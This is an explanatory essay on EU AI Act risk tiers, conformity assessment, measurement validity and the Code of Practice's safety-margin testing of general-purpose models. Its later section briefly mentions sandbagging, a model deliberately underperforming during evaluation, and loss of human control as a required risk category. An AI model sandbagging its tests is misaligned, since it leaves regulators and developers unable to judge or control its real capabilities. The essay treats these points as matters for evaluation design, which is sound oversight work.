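# Can AI systems be assessed reliably under risk-tiered regulation before their capabilities are understood?

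## Risk tiers, conformity assessment and valid measurement

Risk-tiered regulation sets the duties of those who build, sell or use an AI system according to how dangerous lawmakers consider it. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and which the EU amended in July 2026. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. If a system's risk is high but tolerable, its provider (the company or other body that develops it and markets it under its own name) must show before sale that it meets a list of requirements. People disagree about whether this evidence can be trusted, because it comes from tests of systems whose abilities nobody has fully identified and which may behave differently once in use.

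### The tiers of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has four risk tiers, and the top tier consists of outright bans. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth prohibition, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, applies from December 2026.

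The next tier is high-risk systems, which providers may sell only after meeting the Act's strictest requirements. The tier below has only transparency duties, such as disclosing to users that a chatbot is AI and labeling deepfakes. Everything else is minimal risk. According to a guide in the National Law Review, this tier includes most AI, from spam filters to inventory forecasting software, and brings almost no obligations.

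The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two routes into the high-risk tier. One is for AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, covered by the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, which include those on machinery, toys and medical devices. The product must also already require assessment by an outside body, so AI in a product that its manufacturer may assess alone does not qualify this way. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed this route slightly by no longer counting a function that serves only convenience or efficiency as a safety function.

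The other route to the high-risk tier is through a system's intended use. Annex III of the Act lists specific uses in sensitive fields, including biometrics, education, employment, credit, law enforcement and migration, and systems intended for those uses are high-risk by default. A provider can exempt its system by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, but must document that conclusion and register the system. Systems that profile people, meaning they evaluate personal characteristics by automated processing of people's data, cannot be exempted.

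In the worked examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page, recruitment software that scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview is high-risk, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. Software that books interview slots is exempt because it plays no part in choosing anyone.

The interview software can be classified without testing. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page, classification begins with the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies for the system, including its context and conditions. A ranking tool is high-risk from the day its provider offers it for hiring, however well it works. Measurement matters only afterwards, when the provider has to show that the system meets the requirements.

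General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots, fall under a separate regime in which measurement matters from the start. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, explains that the law regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. All providers of these models must meet basic requirements, such as preparing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk, the most capable group, must also evaluate their models, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

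A model belongs in that group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law defines relative to other models. Under the definition that the European Commission reproduces, a model has them if its abilities at least match those seen so far in the leading models of its kind. The definition specifies no particular ability and gives no scale, and the threshold rises whenever a stronger model appears. In practice, much of the classification relies on a presumption based on the computing power used in training, but lawmakers wanted to regulate capability itself, and somebody eventually has to measure it.

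Assessors also need to separate a model's capability, which is what it can do when someone pushes it to, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do. For example, a language model that reads job applications may be able to guess an applicant's ethnicity from a name and an address if a tester asks it to. Whether such guesses affect its scores when a recruiter simply asks for a ranking is a question of propensity. A tester measures capability by trying hard to draw the behaviour out, but has to reproduce ordinary use and observe the model to measure propensity. A good result in one test is little evidence about the other.

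### Conformity assessment

Conformity assessment is the procedure that demonstrates whether a system meets specified legal requirements. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2008 regulation on the marketing of products, under which a product, process, service, person or organisation can be assessed. The term therefore covers both inspecting how a company manages risk and testing what its software does, which are quite different activities.

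The AI Act's requirements cover, among other things, risk management, data quality, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Only high-risk systems must undergo conformity assessment. Banned systems cannot lawfully reach the market, systems in the two lower tiers reach it without assessment, and general-purpose models are subject to the evaluation duties described above instead. The assessor is either the provider itself or a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated for the work. Providers of hiring tools assess their own systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Harmonised standards, which are technical documents requested by the Commission, are meant to supply the detail, but most are still being prepared.

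Under the European Parliament's timeline, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. No provider has yet had to pass a conformity assessment under the Act, so there is no record of whether systems that passed later failed. Evidence about how far these assessments can be trusted has to come mainly from research on testing and from the evaluations that developers of general-purpose models already run.

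The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and it takes that purpose from the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The provider's description of a system therefore affects what an assessor looks for. Suppose a company sells software that forecasts how long an applicant would stay in a job. If the company describes it only that way, an assessor will check whether the forecasts are accurate. But if the company advertises the software in its brochure as a way to find diligent workers, the assessor will have to check whether it does that, which is harder, and accurate forecasts of length of stay will not be enough to show it.

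### Reliability and validity

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes an employer who uses a system trained to predict how long employees stay, treats a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence, and rejects the applicant. The forecast may be quite accurate. The problem lies in the inference about diligence and the decision based on it, two steps that measurement researchers have terms to distinguish.

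Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different assessors, give the same result. If the tool gives one CV a score of 71 on Monday and 71 on Friday, it is reliable in this sense. A conventional statistical model will do that every time, but a tool built on a language model may not because, as Mukundan and colleagues note, such models are sensitive to prompt wording and test settings.

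Low reliability limits how strongly scores can correlate with what they are meant to measure. If each score is a true value plus random error, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true values. A score's correlation with any outside quantity unrelated to the errors can then be no higher than the square root of its reliability. If two runs of the tool on the same applicants correlate at only 0.49, its scores cannot correlate with diligence above √0.49, or 0.7. Even a perfectly reliable tool, whose Monday and Friday scores always agree, may produce scores that have no relation to diligence.

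Diligence is what measurement theorists call a construct, an attribute that people can't observe directly and must infer from results. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is meant to measure. The hiring tool is weak in this respect because how long people stay depends on working conditions and on what other jobs they could get, and a diligent employee with good offers may be the first to leave. More data on length of stay would improve the tool's forecasts without making length of stay a better measure of diligence.

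The AI Act acknowledges the problem in places. Mukundan and colleagues point to Article 10(2)(d), which deals with the assumptions providers make about what their data measure and represent. They also cite a recital on the scientific limitations of systems that infer emotions from biometric data. The Act bans this inference in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses. In that one case, doubts about construct validity helped move a practice into the top risk tier.

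Internal validity is the degree to which a result is sound within the test setting. Suppose the provider trained its tool on 200 past employees, 100 from a town with few other employers and 100 from a city with many. In the town, 80 had stayed a long time in previous jobs because there were few others to move to, compared with only 20 in the city. For the same reason, 80% of the town group stayed with the company for two years, compared with 30% of the city group. Within each group, the rate was the same whatever the employees' earlier record.

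| | Long previous jobs | Short previous jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Town | 64 of 80 stayed | 16 of 20 stayed |
| City | 6 of 20 stayed | 24 of 80 stayed |
| Together | 70 of 100 stayed | 40 of 100 stayed |

In the combined records, 70% of people with long previous jobs stayed, against 40% of the rest. The tool would learn this pattern and predict well for new applicants from the same two places. But within the town or the city alone, job history makes no difference to the chance of staying, so it would be unsound to conclude from these accurate data that people with long previous jobs are the sort who stay. The usual precaution, holding back a random part of the records as a test set, would not expose the mistake, because both parts would contain the same mix of town and city. Mukundan and colleagues make this point about random splits in general, and they use "internal validity" broadly enough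 to cover it, though many researchers keep the term for studies of cause and effect.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test setting. Suppose the same company opens an office that recruits only in the city, where the same share of applicants, 30%, stay whether they have a long or a short job history. The tool separated good prospects from bad in the provider's tests, but it cannot do so at the new office, even though its code has not changed and the original test result was correct. A subtler version of the problem arises even at the old site, because the company knows how long people stayed only if it hired them. Its records are therefore a poor guide to the kind of applicant it has always rejected.

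The tool measures applicants. An assessment of the tool is also a measurement, so the same questions apply to it: whether a different assessor would get the same figure, whether the test measures what the legal requirement is about, and whether the result will hold in the offices where employers use the tool. With a general-purpose model, the assessment of the model is often the only measurement. Reporting the model's score on a set of puzzles as its reasoning ability is the same kind of inference as treating length of stay as diligence, and it may or may not be justified.

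### Three meanings of "reliable assessment"

In everyday speech, a reliable assessment is one that people can depend on, which is broader than the technical meaning of reliability. This everyday sense can mean any of three things, and people can't settle whether AI assessments are reliable until they agree on which one they mean.

Reliability can mean that an assessment is repeatable, so that a second competent assessor, given the same system and documents, would reach the same verdict. This is worth having, if only because it prevents providers from shopping around for a lenient assessor. But superficial checks can also be repeatable. Ten assessors would probably all agree on whether the provider of a hiring tool has a written risk-management plan, without any of them learning how the tool treats applicants.

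It can mean that the result measures what the legal requirement is meant to protect, which under the AI Act is health, safety and fundamental rights. In the invented example, a test of predictive accuracy would come out well for every assessor who ran it. Yet an employer who rejected everyone with a short job history would turn away 80 of the 100 city people and 20 of the 100 town people, and 40 of those 100 rejected people would have stayed. A test can therefore be accurate and repeatable but still miss the harm that led lawmakers to put hiring tools in the high-risk tier.

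It can also mean that a pass justifies release, which requires a judgement as well as a measurement. Mukundan and colleagues separate how well the evidence supports a claim from how bad the consequences are if an institution wrongly relies on it. They also want assessors to ask whether anyone can detect and reverse the errors, and how the system compares with existing practice. Two regulators could accept the same valid figure for the hiring tool and still disagree about allowing it on the market, because one expects recruiters to overrule bad scores and the other does not. Weak evidence may be enough for a tool whose mistakes are easy to undo. This third meaning has legal consequences, because a high-risk system that passes can be sold across the EU, subject to post-market monitoring, in which the provider must collect and review evidence from actual use.

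Hardly anyone objects to repeatable results, but people disagree about how much more an assessment before release can deliver while the capabilities in question remain poorly specified, and about what regulators should do in the meantime. Some hold that assessors can do the job today if they check a system against a purpose its provider has defined and inspect how the provider builds and controls it. Others, thinking mostly of general-purpose models, accept that nobody can measure a dangerous capability exactly, but argue that testers who try hard to elicit it can put an upper bound on it and keep a safety margin below the point of danger. A third group, which includes Mukundan and colleagues, argues that a test result should carry no more legal weight than its validity supports, so regulators and providers must settle what is being measured before they argue about scores. A fourth group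 argues that tests before release should not decide the matter, because too much depends on how people later use a system, and that regulators should rely chiefly on monitoring systems in use and on the power to restrict or withdraw them.

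## The case for assessing a defined purpose and the provider's process

The view that assessors can already assess AI systems reliably comes from product-safety law, under which the EU regulates lifts, toys, pressure vessels and medical devices. *prEN 18286*, a draft standard from CEN, a European standards organisation, places the AI Act in the same system and treats an AI system as a product or part of one. An inspector can approve a lift without a complete theory of how steel fails, but she has to know what load the lift is for, whether it carries that load, and whether the brakes hold when a cable snaps.

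Applied to AI, the argument is that a regulator can leave most of a system's abilities unexplored. Software that looks for fractures in X-rays may also be able to guess a patient's age, but a hospital that buys it to find fractures needs to know how many it misses and how often it raises a false alarm. Testers can measure both by comparing its results with a panel of radiologists' readings of the same X-rays. This view relies on the maker to deal with failures that nobody foresaw, which it can do if it monitors the product in use, hears about mistakes and has staff with the authority to fix or withdraw it. An assessor can check for those arrangements in advance, even when the software is hard to understand.

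### What the provider has to do

The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out the Act's requirements for risk management. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. It must estimate the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, adopt measures against them, and revise the analysis as data from actual use come in. The provider of a tool for ranking warehouse applicants would probably have to consider employers who use it for office jobs, but it would not have to consider everything a determined stranger could make the software do.

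The provider should remove or reduce risks through design as far as it can, add controls for those it cannot remove, and give users information and sometimes training. Any remaining risk must be acceptable, but the article gives no scale for judging acceptability. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information, so it excludes harm that depends wholly on how an employer treats the people it rejects.

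Providers must test their systems before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set before testing and that suit the intended purpose. Setting them in advance matters because a provider that picks its metric after seeing the results can usually find one on which its system looks good.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, interprets robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, backup systems are one way to achieve robustness, and providers of systems that keep learning must guard against feedback loops. A hiring tool that learned from the careers of people it had selected would create such a loop, since its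 early mistakes would shape its later training data.

The provider must state its accuracy figures and metrics in the instructions for use, but Article 15 contains no numbers. Instead, the Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. Supporters of the product approach can answer that no single number would suit both a toy and a cancer test. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) says that terms such as "appropriate accuracy" need to be interpreted for a specific use and its risks. A defined purpose gives the assessor a basis for that interpretation.

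Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for how it works. The European Commission's *Article 17* page lists thirteen things the system must include. Among them are a schedule of tests before, during and after development, procedures for handling data and reporting serious incidents, a system for monitoring the product after sale, and a record of which managers and staff are responsible for what. A small provider may run a lighter version if it is still rigorous enough to make the product comply.

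Buscemi and colleagues matched the Act's requirements to ways of checking them, which they divide into controls and tests. Controls examine procedures and safeguards, such as whether a human operator can take over from the system at any time. Tests examine behaviour, for instance by attacking the system to find its weaknesses. The researchers regard the two as mutually reinforcing. A company with an excellent procedure for reporting errors may still sell a tool that makes far too many of them, and passing every test does not show that the company would notice if the tool started to fail.

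### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Under Article 43, the provider alone checks compliance for systems in seven of the eight fields in Annex III, including hiring, education and law enforcement. Following the procedure in Annex VI, it verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation.

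The remaining field is biometrics, which includes face recognition. Under Article 43, a provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", substitute rules that the European Commission can adopt. Otherwise it must go to a notified body under Annex VII. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, goes through the procedure in the law for that product, with the AI Act's requirements added.

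| System | Procedure | Outside assessor | Later outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and other non-biometric uses in Annex III | Annex VI | No | No |
| Biometrics, standards fully applied | Provider chooses Annex VI or VII | Only under Annex VII | Only under Annex VII |
| Biometrics, standards missing or partly applied | Annex VII | Yes | Yes |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A | The product's own procedure, with additions from the AI Act | Yes, unless product law lets the manufacturer rely on standards instead | Yes, with the same exception |

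The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes how a notified body decides whether the provider's quality management system meets Article 17 and examines the technical documentation for the particular AI system. Where relevant, the body gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can require more evidence or further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have failed. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

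After issuing a certificate, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again. The provider must also tell the body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The assessor begins with records and behaviour and looks inside the model only if those don't settle whether the system complies, an order that fits the product-safety view well.

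A substantial modification triggers a new conformity assessment, whoever carried out the first. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment do not trigger a new one. The Commission can also extend some or all of Annex VII to hiring tools and the other self-assessed uses. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

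### The standards that should supply the detail

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn phrases such as "appropriate accuracy" into methods that any competent company can follow. A provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, so authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, the presumption extends to Articles 9 to 15. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said the presumption takes effect only once the Commission has reviewed the finished standard, been satisfied with it and published a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

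CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations writing the standards, missed their deadlines in 2025, and the European Union gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the organisations adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026 and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite, the rest of which is still in development.

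EN 18286 covers quality management, so a company can follow an official standard for organising its work, but there is none yet for measuring how accurate or robust its system is. The product-safety view depends on both kinds of standard. If the high-risk rules applied today and the Commission had issued no common specifications, every provider of a biometric system would also need an outside assessor, because Article 43 allows self-assessment only where there are standards to apply.

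### Diabetic retinopathy

The approach works best where everyone agrees on what the system should find. One example is software that screens photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The software reports whether a patient has referable disease, meaning it is serious enough for a specialist to examine. As diagnostic software, it would normally fall under the EU's medical devices law and go to a notified body for assessment.

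Mukundan and colleagues are sceptical of many AI measurements but accept this one. The disease has a clinical definition and visible signs, so there is a biological reason to expect a photograph to show it. Assessors can also check the software's answers against an accepted reference standard, ophthalmologists' gradings of the photographs. Mukundan and colleagues cite a 2016 evaluation by Gulshan and colleagues, which used existing images and found that the software caught a high share of diseased cases (sensitivity) and correctly cleared a high share of healthy ones (specificity).

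A threshold set in advance is easy to apply to such a target. Suppose a provider promises to show, with 95% confidence, that its software catches at least 90% of cases. If it catches 188 out of 200 in a test, or 94%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89.8% to 96.5%, so the provider has narrowly failed to show what it promised. If it caught 940 out of 1,000, also 94%, the interval would run from about 92.4% to 95.3% and the provider would have succeeded. The assessor can do this calculation without knowing how the network recognises the disease.

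The intended purpose matters here too, because it should specify which patients the software is for. Suppose its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 95%. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients have referable disease, it flags 90 of them and 45 of the other 900, so about 67% of flagged patients have the disease. In a screening programme where only 20 of 1,000 have the disease, it flags 18 of them and 49 of the other 980, so about 27% of flagged patients have it, although the sensitivity and specificity are the same. An assessor who knows where the provider intends to sell the software can calculate this before anyone is screened.

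Mukundan and colleagues approve the software only for detecting the disease in photographs. They want further evidence before anyone relies on it for referral or treatment decisions in a particular clinic, because graders disagree, image quality varies and patient populations differ. This fits the product-safety view, which also ties approval to a specified use. It is unclear how many high-risk systems resemble this one. A hiring tool said to find diligent workers, for example, has no equivalent of the ophthalmologists' gradings. Its assessor would first have to decide what counts as diligence, and the Act's procedure offers little guidance on that.

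### Checks that happen once or cover only half

Jacobs and colleagues agree that assessors should examine both the system and the company behind it, but they object that the Act's procedures often don't require this. All four work for the German Accreditation Body, which vets outside assessors, so they know outside assessment well, and they would like more of it.

Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection is inconclusive for a system that keeps learning, or for a "black box" whose behaviour people cannot adequately predict. The learning system may get worse after the inspection, and the black box may do something that the inspection did not reveal. It is therefore essential to assess how the company handles changes and surprises, and whether it follows its own procedures becomes clear only over time. Annex VII largely satisfies Jacobs and colleagues because it combines an examination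 of the system with repeated audits of the company.

Annex VI does not satisfy them. A provider of hiring software must check its own quality management system before sale and monitor the software afterwards, but no notified body checks whether it does. The criticism is strongest for systems that keep learning. If the model stays fixed, an early test remains informative about the software for longer, although the applicants and employers may change.

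Defenders of self-assessment can point out that a substantial modification requires a new assessment and that the Commission can bring in notified bodies if the system works badly. Providers also have a financial reason to be careful. A manufacturer uses the CE marking to declare that its product complies with EU law, but Jacobs and colleagues note that the marking does not protect the manufacturer from liability if the product causes harm. Nobody can yet say whether these pressures are enough. Jacobs and colleagues base their argument on a close comparison of legal procedures.

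Their other criticism concerns AI inside regulated products. For some toys and protective equipment, a notified body examines the product's design, and the manufacturer then declares that each unit matches the approved type. This is sensible for a helmet, but for software it could miss a feedback loop that makes the system more biased over time, because nobody has to examine how the manufacturer monitors the system. Other product laws allow an audit of the manufacturer's quality system without an examination of the product's design.

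The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment would have added an assessment of the quality management system for AI in products, but it would also have deleted the clause of Article 43(3) that requires a check of the technical documentation and allows the assessor to run tests. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would replace one weakness with another, because an assessor could then approve the company without examining its AI.

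The legislators avoided that outcome. The European Union's final text, published in the Official Journal a week after the article appeared, keeps the examination of documents and data, the tests, and access to the model as a last resort. It adds the assessment of the quality management system and the periodic audits from Annex VII. For AI in the products it covers, the new Article 43(3) therefore requires most of what Jacobs and colleagues asked for.

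Where product law lets a manufacturer avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer may still do so if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Most of those standards do not exist yet, so this option is of little use now, but it will become available as they appear. The amendment also removed machinery from Article 43(3), and the Commission now has to write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. The amendment did not add outside audits for hiring, education and credit, where providers will continue to assess themselves.

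### Models without a single purpose

General-purpose models are the hardest case for this view. A large language model can draft letters, write code, tutor children and rank job applicants, and its provider may describe its purpose only as helping people with text. Article 9 requires thresholds suited to the intended purpose, but a threshold suitable for a tutor may be useless for a programmer. The duty to consider foreseeable misuse does not solve this problem, because the list of foreseeable misuses for such a model has no obvious end.

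Defenders reply that regulators should assess what people build with the model. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties that follow. If a firm turns a chatbot into a hiring tool, it has to test how the tool handles job applications, and the chatbot's knowledge of chemistry hardly matters. The amended Article 25 also requires the original provider to supply enough documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give technical access for testing.

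The original provider can avoid that obligation by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate rule requires suppliers of models and components to agree in writing on the information and access that a high-risk provider needs, and its open-source exemption does not cover general-purpose models. But that rule helps only a company that sets out to build a regulated product and negotiates with its supplier. An employer who pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a ranking may also have given it a high-risk purpose, and probably few such employers would carry out a conformity assessment.

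Some uses of a model involve no product at all. A person who asks it for help breaking into a company's network has not put anything on the market, so there is no new provider to assess and no intended purpose to test against. Defenders of the product-safety view can reasonably answer that product assessment was never meant to cover such uses, which is why the Act has separate duties for the most capable models. That answer is consistent, but it means that assessors who start from a defined purpose can judge a tool built on the model, while someone else still has to find out how much the model itself could help an attacker.

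## The case for bounding capabilities with a safety margin

Supporters of safety margins think testers can estimate well enough how much a model could help an attacker, even if nobody fully understands the model. A test score shows only the minimum a model can do. A model that completes 34% of a set of hacking tasks might complete more with better tools or more attempts. Regulators need an upper limit, so testers push the model as hard as a capable attacker would, add an allowance for what they may have missed, and treat the total as the model's ability. This total will probably be too high, just as a flood wall built a metre above the highest flood on record will probably be higher than it needs to be.

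### From risk scenario to decision

The EU's version of this approach is in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice. The chapter is for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the experts who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties it covers.

A provider starts by identifying risks, and must always examine four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. One for cyberattacks might describe a small criminal group with ordinary programming skills that uses the model to break into a hospital's network. The scenario affects all the later steps because it determines whose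 skills and tools the testers have to match.

The provider then evaluates the model, for example with question sets, simulated tasks, or trials that measure how much better people perform with the model's help. Some testing must be open-ended, to look for abilities nobody thought to list. The provider combines the results with other information, such as past incidents and interviews with experts, to work out the steps that could lead to the harm and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number, a range, or just a word such as "moderate".

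To judge whether a risk is acceptable, the provider compares the model with capability tiers that it has defined. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached, so the provider has to describe a more dangerous model before it has one. It must also estimate when it will build a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far. For risks outside the four, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

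Each provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that providers do this in advance, so that they cannot relax the criteria just before a release. If a provider revises its criteria later, it must record how and why, and give the new version, unredacted, to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, within five business days.

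The provider incorporates a safety margin when it applies its criteria to the model. The margin must suit the risk and allow for three sources of uncertainty. The danger may grow after the assessment, for instance because the model gains new abilities. The assessment may be wrong, since testers may have missed some of what the model can do and similar assessments may have been inaccurate before. People may also find ways around the safeguards. The Chapter gives no figure or formula for the margin.

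The provider may proceed only if the risks are acceptable with the margin included. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. In its report to the AI Office, the provider must justify its decision, give details of the margin, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

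### What a margin does to a score

Suppose a provider tests for the hospital scenario with simulated break-ins and counts a model that completes 50% of them as having reached the dangerous tier. Its new model completes 34%. When the provider retested earlier models with better prompts and tools, their scores rose by as much as 10 points, so it adds 10 points for what its testers may have missed this time. It adds another 8 for the gains it expects after release. The total is 52%, so the provider treats the model as having reached the dangerous tier, although no test has shown that it has. In effect, the 18-point margin lowers the threshold from 50% to 32%.

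The outcome depends on how the provider calculates the margin. If the earlier scores had risen by only 7 points, the total would be 49% and the model would pass. The provider might also argue against simply adding the two allowances, since both errors are unlikely to be at their largest together. A common way to combine independent errors is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives √(10² + 8²), or about 12.8, which would put the total at 46.8%, and the model would again pass. But simple addition is easier to defend, because the formula suits errors that are as likely to be too high as too low, and testers who overlook a technique nearly always score a model too low.

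Chance also matters, because with 100 tasks the 95% confidence interval around 34% would run from about 25.5% to 43.7%. More tasks would narrow the interval, as more cases did for the eye-screening software, but the provider can estimate the other two allowances only from experience.

### How hard testers have to push

Better testing allows a smaller margin. Appendix 3 of the Chapter therefore sets standards for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capabilities. Testers must use state-of-the-art techniques, such as extra computing time, better tools, tailored prompts and further training. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

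At a minimum, testers have to be as good as the attackers in the scenario at getting help from the model, and they have to test it under the conditions in which people will use it. In the hospital scenario, they would have to match the criminal group's skill and give the model the tools its customers are likely to connect. This is more manageable than finding the most a model could ever do. Nobody could confirm that a tester had done that, but a provider can hire people who are better at this kind of testing than most criminals.

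The testing team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Suitable qualifications include a PhD or equivalent research experience, having designed a recognised evaluation for that risk, or three years' work in the field. The team needs adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may appear unable to do it. It also needs enough time, and the European Commission considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.

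Four working weeks is a short time to design, run and analyse an evaluation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to test its models every three months under its own safety policy. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that this schedule forced its teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over thorough ones, and that it changed the interval to six months in 2024.

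Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with adequate access, information and time. The provider may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. External testing is not required if the model counts as "similarly safe" to an earlier one, or if the provider cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the provider must treat the missing outside evidence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Chapter does not specify how much extra caution that requires.

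Appendix 3 also requires evaluations to be rigorous, which it defines as having internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Under the glossary's definitions, internal validity means that results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting", and external validity means that they can be used "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may promote all three.

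Construct validity is not among the named criteria, so the provider does not have to name the attribute it wants to measure and show that the test measures it. If the provider in the example replaced its simulated break-ins with a quiz on network security, the scores could meet all three criteria and still measure only recall of facts. A strict assessor could still object, because the Chapter requires methods appropriate to the risk and a quiz score is a poor guide to what a model does in a real attack.

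### Models that count as "similarly safe"

Repeating every step for a weaker version of a model that a provider has already assessed would be wasteful, so Appendix 2 lets the provider compare a new model with a "safe reference model". If the new model is similarly safe or safer with regard to a risk, the provider needs no external evaluators for that risk, before release or during later monitoring. If this is true for every risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly update of its report.

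The comparison has three conditions. The provider must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities, though the provider may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk. There must also be no other known difference or reason to expect materially more risk. The provider must allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin".

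The exemption from outside testing thus depends partly on scores from benchmarks that the provider runs. If the benchmarks miss a dangerous ability, they may miss it in both models. A model that has not gone through the Chapter's own process can still serve as the reference if it was on the market before the European Commission published the Chapter in July 2025, provided the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. If a reference model later loses that status, the provider has six months to find another or to complete the steps it skipped.

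Anthropic has used similar reasoning under its own policy. In June 2026, it concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automating AI research because the model scored lower than the stronger Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This is sensible as long as Anthropic judged Mythos 5 correctly. If it did not, the error carries over to every model it clears by comparison with Mythos 5.

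### When developers cannot rule a capability out

Some developers classified models cautiously before the Code existed. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic science education obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. A model could stay under the weaker ASL-2 protections only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic therefore had to show that a model was safely below the thresholds, and a model whose status was unclear would get the stronger protections.

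Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the first time the company could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3 protections. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had been far enough below the threshold for Anthropic to rule this out. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was over the threshold, but released it with the protections as a precaution. These included tighter security against theft of the model and filters that blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. The company added that it might remove them if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

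A year later the question was still open for a much stronger model. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results, that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes this threshold. It applied strong filters anyway. It added that it may analyse a threshold in less detail once the corresponding safeguards are in place, because the answer then matters less to the overall risk. By July, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5 as having the capability.

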